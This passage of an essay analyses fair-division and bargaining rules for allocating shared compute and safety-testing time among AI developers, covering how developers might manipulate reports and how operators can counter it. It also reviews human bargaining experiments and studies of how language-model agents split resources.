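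### Building private capacity for leverage

A developer can also influence the division by improving its fallback, which determines its payoff if the parties don't agree. Disagreement point monotonicity requires that a party not end up with less when this disagreement payoff rises and everything else stays the same. Lahiri (1988), in *Monotonicity with Respect to the Disagreement Point and A New Solution*, proposes a rule that gives the party more in this case, and considers that increase intuitive. It is intuitive if the fallback already exists, but less so if a developer builds it only to get a better deal.

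For a single uniform pool in which payoffs equal shares, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give A

(1 + d_A − d_B) / 2,

where d_A and d_B are the fallbacks. Every 0.1 that A adds to its fallback gains it 0.05, even if it retires the machines as soon as it joins the pool. Suppose that private capacity worth 0.3 costs the equivalent of 0.12. If A alone builds it, A's share rises from 0.5 to 0.65, for a net gain of 0.03. If B does the same, both are back at 0.5 and have each wasted 0.12.

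A gets this leverage only from capacity it would give up by joining. If A kept its private cluster running either way, the cluster would raise A's payoff by the same amount with or without an agreement, so A would still get half the pool.

If the operator can't check a developer's claim, the claim can raise the developer's share just as a cluster can. When A threatened to launch without tests, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gave it 5.25 tester-weeks instead of 4, so even a developer that would never launch untested has a reason to say it would.

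DRF removes this incentive by ignoring fallbacks, but a developer with a good enough fallback may then refuse to join. If A's own cluster is worth 0.6, A won't join for half the pool. The operator could start from an equal split and raise a developer's share only as far as needed to match its fallback. A would then get 0.6, but with a fallback worth 0.3 it would still get half. This satisfies disagreement point monotonicity, because A never loses from a better fallback. The operator would have to verify only fallbacks worth more than half the pool.

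### Checking reports and penalizing waste

An operator who wants to use equal fractions for safety testing needs to audit the test plans before dividing the time, because the padding won't show up in records of what the testers did. When A claims 12 weeks and gets 6, the testers spend all 6 on real tests and never reach the fake ones in the other half of the plan.

The operator could instead choose at random which of A's tests to run. If half of a 12-week plan is padding, then on average only 3 of A's 6 weeks go to tests it wants, compared with 4 if it had reported honestly. A therefore loses testing time by padding, and nobody has to judge the plan. But the testers can no longer start with the most important questions, so an audit by someone who understands the tests would be better if the operator can arrange one.

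Ghodsi and colleagues suggest measuring what each user's tasks consume on a cluster instead of relying on reports. Usage records would show that A had left a third of the memory idle in the three-developer market. They would also show A working its chips hard after claiming they were almost worthless. Usage records work particularly well with the Nash solution when utilities are additive, because small lies about chips a developer never received don't matter.

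But users can also change their behavior to suit the records. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a cloud provider that set separate quotas for the map and reduce stages of data processing. Some users found that the map quota was low, so they ran map work in reduce slots. Similarly, in the story that Ai2 cites, users ran pointless loops because a search company gave dedicated machines only to those who kept them busy enough.

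Penalties for unused allocations have the same weakness. In the three-developer market, A gains 22% of the GPUs by wasting 33% of the memory. A penalty would stop this if A lost more than 0.67% of the GPUs for each 1% of the memory it wasted, but A could avoid the penalty by filling the memory with useless data. A penalty also discourages honest developers from asking for capacity they might need, so the operator should waive it if they return the capacity early enough for someone else to use it.

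Another approach limits how much one report can change the division. Lou and Luo start from a description of the fair division with the highest total output, which balances the load on two resources. They then add a correction for a single developer so that nobody can gain by manipulating the balancing point.

### Procedures that make honesty unnecessary

If the developers know each other's payoffs, the operator could also let them play a game whose outcome is the chosen solution. Goel and Krishnaswamy describe their own knockout procedure for leximin and a game by Hervé Moulin for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In Moulin's game, each developer bids a fraction, and the developer with the highest bid, p, proposes a division. Anyone who rejects the proposal gets their best outcome with probability p and the disagreement outcome otherwise. The winner must therefore offer everyone else at least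 a fraction p of their best possible payoff.

Suppose A's payoff equals its share of a single pool and B's is the square root of its share. If A wins with a bid of 0.5, it can give B a quarter of the pool, which B values at 0.5, and keep a payoff of 0.75. B would do better to bid 0.6, give A 60% of the pool and keep a payoff of 0.63. The bids stop rising at about 0.62, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, where the winner keeps the same fraction it promises the other.

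If the developers take turns making offers and each delay makes them lose a little, the outcome approaches the Nash solution's division as that loss approaches zero.

Leximin needs a more complicated procedure because each bid has to list a separate promised payoff for every developer. Suppose three developers should end up with 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. The second could bid 0.6, 1 and 0.65. The 1 it lists for itself is false, but no other developer's right to reject depends on that number. This bid beats an honest one because its second-lowest payoff is 0.65 instead of 0.6. The second developer can then propose 0.6, 0.6 and 0.65, which gives the third 0.65 instead of 0.7. The knockout procedure prevents this manipulation.

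These procedures are hard to use among commercial rivals, who tend to keep their training plans secret. Like the knockout procedure, Moulin's procedure assumes that a developer's best outcome leaves the others with nothing, which isn't true in the testing example. Goel and Krishnaswamy warn that their procedure doesn't stop developers from colluding.

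## Do people and AI agents divide as the axioms say?

People in bargaining experiments usually reach efficient agreements, and a party whose options improve rarely ends up with less. But people regularly violate scale invariance, because they compare their payoffs and try to equalize them. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both scale invariant, so neither is a very good predictor of their agreements.

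### Dollars, poker chips and lottery tickets

In *Two-Person Bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen (1974) had 30 pairs of male undergraduates bargain face to face, with ten pairs in each of three versions of a bargaining game. In the first, each pair could share a dollar if they agreed how to divide it, and all ten pairs split it equally. In the second, one player could not receive more than 60 cents. All ten pairs still split the dollar equally, as independence of irrelevant alternatives requires. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would have given the capped player 37.5 cents.

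In the third version, the players divided 60 poker chips, worth 2 cents each to one player and 1 cent each to the other. A scale-invariant rule that splits the dollar equally must give each player 30 chips. All ten pairs instead gave 20 chips to the first player and 40 to the second, so that each earned 40 cents.

The second version counts against the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution but not against individual monotonicity, although Nydegger and Owen thought it supported Nash's axiom over this one. Lifting the cap improves the capped player's options, and individual monotonicity requires only that this player then get no less. Players got 50 cents with or without the cap. Splitting the money equally satisfies both axioms, which is possible because it violates scale invariance.

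A cent may not be worth the same to everyone, so equal money need not mean equal payoffs. In 1979, Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf avoided this problem by having people bargain over lottery tickets, an experiment they review in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (1982). A player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a personal prize and otherwise got nothing. Each player's share of the tickets was therefore their payoff in utility, which is defined by choices between gambles.

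When both prizes were $1, players split the tickets equally. When the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75, the eight pairs in which each player knew only their own prize still split the tickets almost equally. In the 11 pairs who knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got about two-thirds of the tickets on average, most of the way from an equal split to the 75% that would have equalized their expected winnings. Scale invariance therefore failed only when the players could compare prizes. Capping one player at 60% of the tickets made almost no difference when the prizes were equal.

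In a 1982 experiment with 46 pairs, Roth and Malouf found that people don't always follow scale invariance, even when the cash values are hidden. In one game, player 1 could have up to 150 chips and player 2 up to 75, and player 2 lost one chip for every two that player 1 gained. Scale invariance would give them 75 and 37.5. Most pairs who didn't know the cash value of each other's chips took 50 each. People seem to equalize whatever both sides can see. If a cluster operator published only GPU-hours, developers might expect equal GPU-hours, and if it published completed training runs, they might expect equal numbers of runs.

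But few people insisted on equality when it was wasteful. In another game, one player could have up to a 60% chance of winning and the other up to 30%, and raising one player's chance didn't lower the other's. Players agreed on 60% and 30% in 17 of 19 negotiations. Only one pair chose 30% each, which is the egalitarian solution.

This avoids waste but conflicts with strong monotonicity, as leximin does when applied to raw GPU-hours. If the limits disappeared and the players then split the tickets equally, the first player would drop from 60% to 50%.

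### Hens, eggs and taxes

Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, tested individual monotonicity directly, with 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens and could chat and make offers freely. Each egg earned a cent in Paris or a yen in Tokyo. The 12 situations varied in how many eggs each player's hens laid, what tax the players paid, and how many hens each would get without an agreement.

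When one player's hens laid twice as many eggs, most pairs gave that player 50 hens and the other 100, so each earned 100. Under scale invariance, each player would have received 75 hens, as when their hens were equally productive.

To test monotonicity, Navarro and Veszteg taxed one player's earnings above a threshold at 66%. In two situations, the threshold was low enough to rule out the agreements that people usually reached without the tax. The tax made the taxed player's options worse and left the partner's best possible payoff unchanged, so individual monotonicity requires that the taxed player earn no more than before. Taxed players earned about 11 units less, and their partners earned about 10 more. The tax made no significant difference in one of the Paris comparisons, which is also consistent with the axiom.

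The Nash solution would also have passed this test. Navarro and Veszteg set each threshold at what the taxed player would earn under the Nash solution, so it predicts no change. A harder test would resemble the partition upgrade, where the Nash solution leaves B worse off.

They also compared all the agreements with several rules. An agreement can match more than one.

| Rule | Share of agreements that match | Average distance from the agreements |
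|---|---|---|
| Equal earnings | 45.5% | 20.6 |
| Equal earnings, adjusted to match fallbacks | 43.0% | 11.7 |
| Nash solution | 27.7% | 17.3 |
| Egalitarian solution | 24.4% | 15.2 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 12.7% | 17.3 |

The second rule, which economists call deal-me-out, gives players equal earnings unless one player's fallback is worth more than an equal share, in which case that player gets just enough to match it. On average, this rule comes closest to the agreements players reach, though exactly equal earnings are slightly more common.

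Some players even accepted less than they would have received without an agreement, which bargaining theorists usually assume nobody would do. When equal earnings gave the player with the higher disagreement payoff 17% less than that payoff, 32% of agreements were still equal. This share fell to about 19% when the shortfall was 44%, and to zero when it was 62%.

Navarro and Veszteg repeated the experiment with 84 other people, using tokens instead of hens, and reached the same conclusions about monotonicity and scale invariance. They also found support for independence of irrelevant alternatives, but whether that axiom holds may depend on who is bargaining. In *Effect of reduced opportunities on bargaining outcomes*, Banerjee (2020) ranked some participants by their test results before they negotiated. He concludes that the axiom holds only when the parties are in symmetric positions. The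 evidence from his simplest comparison is fairly weak. Removing options had no clear effect on bargaining between unranked participants (p = 0.30) and only a suggestive effect when ranks differed (p = 0.06).

### When more agreements become possible

In *Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints*, Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello enlarged the feasible set and measured who gained. A buyer and a seller had two minutes to agree on how much the seller would produce and how many tokens the buyer would pay. A buyer with few tokens could not pay for the most profitable quantity. Giving the buyer more tokens made more agreements possible, but mainly raised the seller's best possible payoff.

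The researchers gave buyers 30, 60 or 315 tokens, with 50 participants in each group and 2,226 usable rounds overall. The table shows the buyer's gain under each rule and the average gain in the experiment. The Kalai-Smorodinsky figures follow from the same payoff formulas.

| Buyer's tokens | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 54.4 | about 57 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
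| 60 | 58.2 | about 60 | 41.7 | 42.1 |
| 315 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.1 |

Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, the buyer loses when its tokens increase from 60 to 315, much as A lost when the operator lifted B's cap. In the experiment, both buyers and sellers gained at each step, as strong monotonicity requires. The sellers' average gain rose from 25.1 to 40.7 and then to 51.0. The egalitarian solution predicted the amounts closely.

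However, people who split the gains equally would produce the same results without caring about monotonicity. Each participant also had the same token limit throughout, so nobody experienced an improvement that left them better or worse off.

To check whether people were splitting equally out of habit, Duffy and colleagues weakened the sellers' position. In new sessions, a seller's accepted offer took effect only 25% or 50% of the time, while a buyer's accepted offer always took effect. The buyers' average share rose to 54% and 57%, respectively. Participants were not committed to equal splits, but they stayed fairly close to them.

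When buyers had only 30 tokens, choosing equality produced over a quarter less total gain than the Nash solution would have. People may choose differently when the larger total is easier to see. In *Focality and Efficiency-Equality Tradeoffs in Bargaining*, Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2015) varied the contracts that pairs could choose from. Many pairs chose an unequal contract with higher total earnings over an equal, efficient one.

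### The Alabama paradox

Legislators have also had to decide how much monotonicity matters. In the Alabama paradox, a state could lose a seat because the US House of Representatives was enlarged. This can happen when a formula rounds each state's proportional share down and then gives the leftover seats to the states with the largest fractional remainders.

The same thing can happen with whole machines. Suppose A and B are each entitled to three-sevenths of a cluster and C to one-seventh.

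| Machines | Exact shares of A and B | Exact share of C | Machines for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.29 each | 1.43 | 4, 4, 2 |
| 11 | 4.71 each | 1.57 | 5, 5, 1 |

With 10 machines, C has the largest fraction and gets the one left over. If the operator buys an eleventh, two are left over, but A and B now have larger fractions and get them, so C ends up with half as many machines as before.

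The current House formula prevents this, but it doesn't guarantee that a state's seats will equal its exact share rounded up or down. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai consider the change in formula only indirect evidence that monotonicity matters as much as proportionality, because they knew of no experiment in which people had to choose between the two.

The history suggests that a formula is hard to defend if it visibly gives one party less because there is more to share. It is weaker evidence that people value monotonicity as much as proportionality, because a state is sure to notice a lost seat, while a rounding guarantee is rather technical. The legislators who chose the formulas also had their own seats at stake. And because the paradox concerns resource monotonicity, it is little guide to how people would respond when one party's software improves.

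### How AI agents divide resources

Experiments with AI agents have not yet shown whether the agents' agreements are closer to the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but they provide some evidence on how often agents split resources equally. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of language-model agents requested shared resources for projects with different needs. They asked for identical amounts of a resource in 12.5% of rounds, and almost half of those rounds had suboptimal outcomes.

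The rate of equal splits was 15.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 12.7% for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 10.7% for GPT-5 Mini. The researchers think the agents used equal division as a shortcut instead of asking what the other agent needed. Stronger models might ask more questions. Navarro and Veszteg counted equal earnings rather than equal amounts of a resource, so their 45.5% for people in Paris and Tokyo isn't comparable with these rates.

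Other experiments measure generosity or efficiency. According to *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models gave away more than people did when free to divide money however they liked. When another player proposed the division, every model except DeepSeek's would accept less than people would. A developer might not want an agent this accommodating to negotiate the developer's share of a cluster.

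*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that even the strongest agents missed some gains from trade. This may not be a flaw in the agents, because Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller have private valuations, no voluntary, self-financing procedure that gives them reason to be honest can always capture every gain.

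Some experiments are not designed to distinguish the bargaining solutions. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) has a buyer agent and a seller agent negotiate a price, then compares that price with the Nash solution. Every dollar the buyer saves costs the seller a dollar, so the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all split the gains equally.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a test in which two agents divide two resources of 100 units each. One agent values the first resource at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other agent has the reverse values. If each takes the resource it values more, each gets 200, but if they split both resources equally, each gets only 150. The researchers expect agents to choose the equal split unless the negotiation procedure guides them toward something better. The test could show whether agents waste value by splitting everything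 equally, but not whether they follow the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, because both give each agent 200.

The partition upgrade would be a better test. After the upgrade, the Nash solution gives A a payoff of 1 and B a payoff of 0.7, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each about 0.77, and an equal split of both partitions gives each 0.5. Researchers could also pay A twice as much money per unit of payoff to distinguish agents that equalize money from agents that equalize fractions of their best outcomes.

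AI agents may bargain much as people do. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes research by Chen and Huang in which AI suppliers negotiating with human retailers reproduced many of the patterns seen between people. But the AI suppliers behaved stably only when given instructions about the lowest profit to accept.

### Does behavior tell us what is fair?

Nydegger and Owen argue that a subject's irrational behavior does not undermine the logic of an axiom. People may split equally because it is simple or because they fear a refusal, even if they think another division would be fairer. In the lottery experiment, players divided the tickets differently depending on whether they knew each other's prizes, which suggests that people's choices don't follow one fixed principle.

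The experimental violations of scale invariance are a particularly poor reason to reject the axiom for AI developers, because most of the participants who violated it could compare their earnings in money. Developers often have no such common unit for the value of a training run or a safety test.

On the other hand, a rule has to work for the people who live under it. Navarro and Veszteg look for axioms that a representative bargainer would accept, which they consider a way to study fairness. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai likewise treat the legislators' choices as evidence about which properties matter. If people keep objecting to a rule after they understand how it works, its designers should at least ask whether the objection rests on a good reason that they overlooked.

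Behavior is better evidence about whether people will accept a rule than about whether the rule is fair. AI agents' choices are even weaker evidence about fairness, because they depend on how companies trained the agents. But acceptance matters when developers can leave the pool. In 64% of the pairs in Paris and Tokyo that failed to agree, the player with the worse fallback refused to earn less than the other, even when the first offer would have left both better off than no agreement. A developer might reject an unequal share of a cluster for the same reason, even if leaving would make it worse off.
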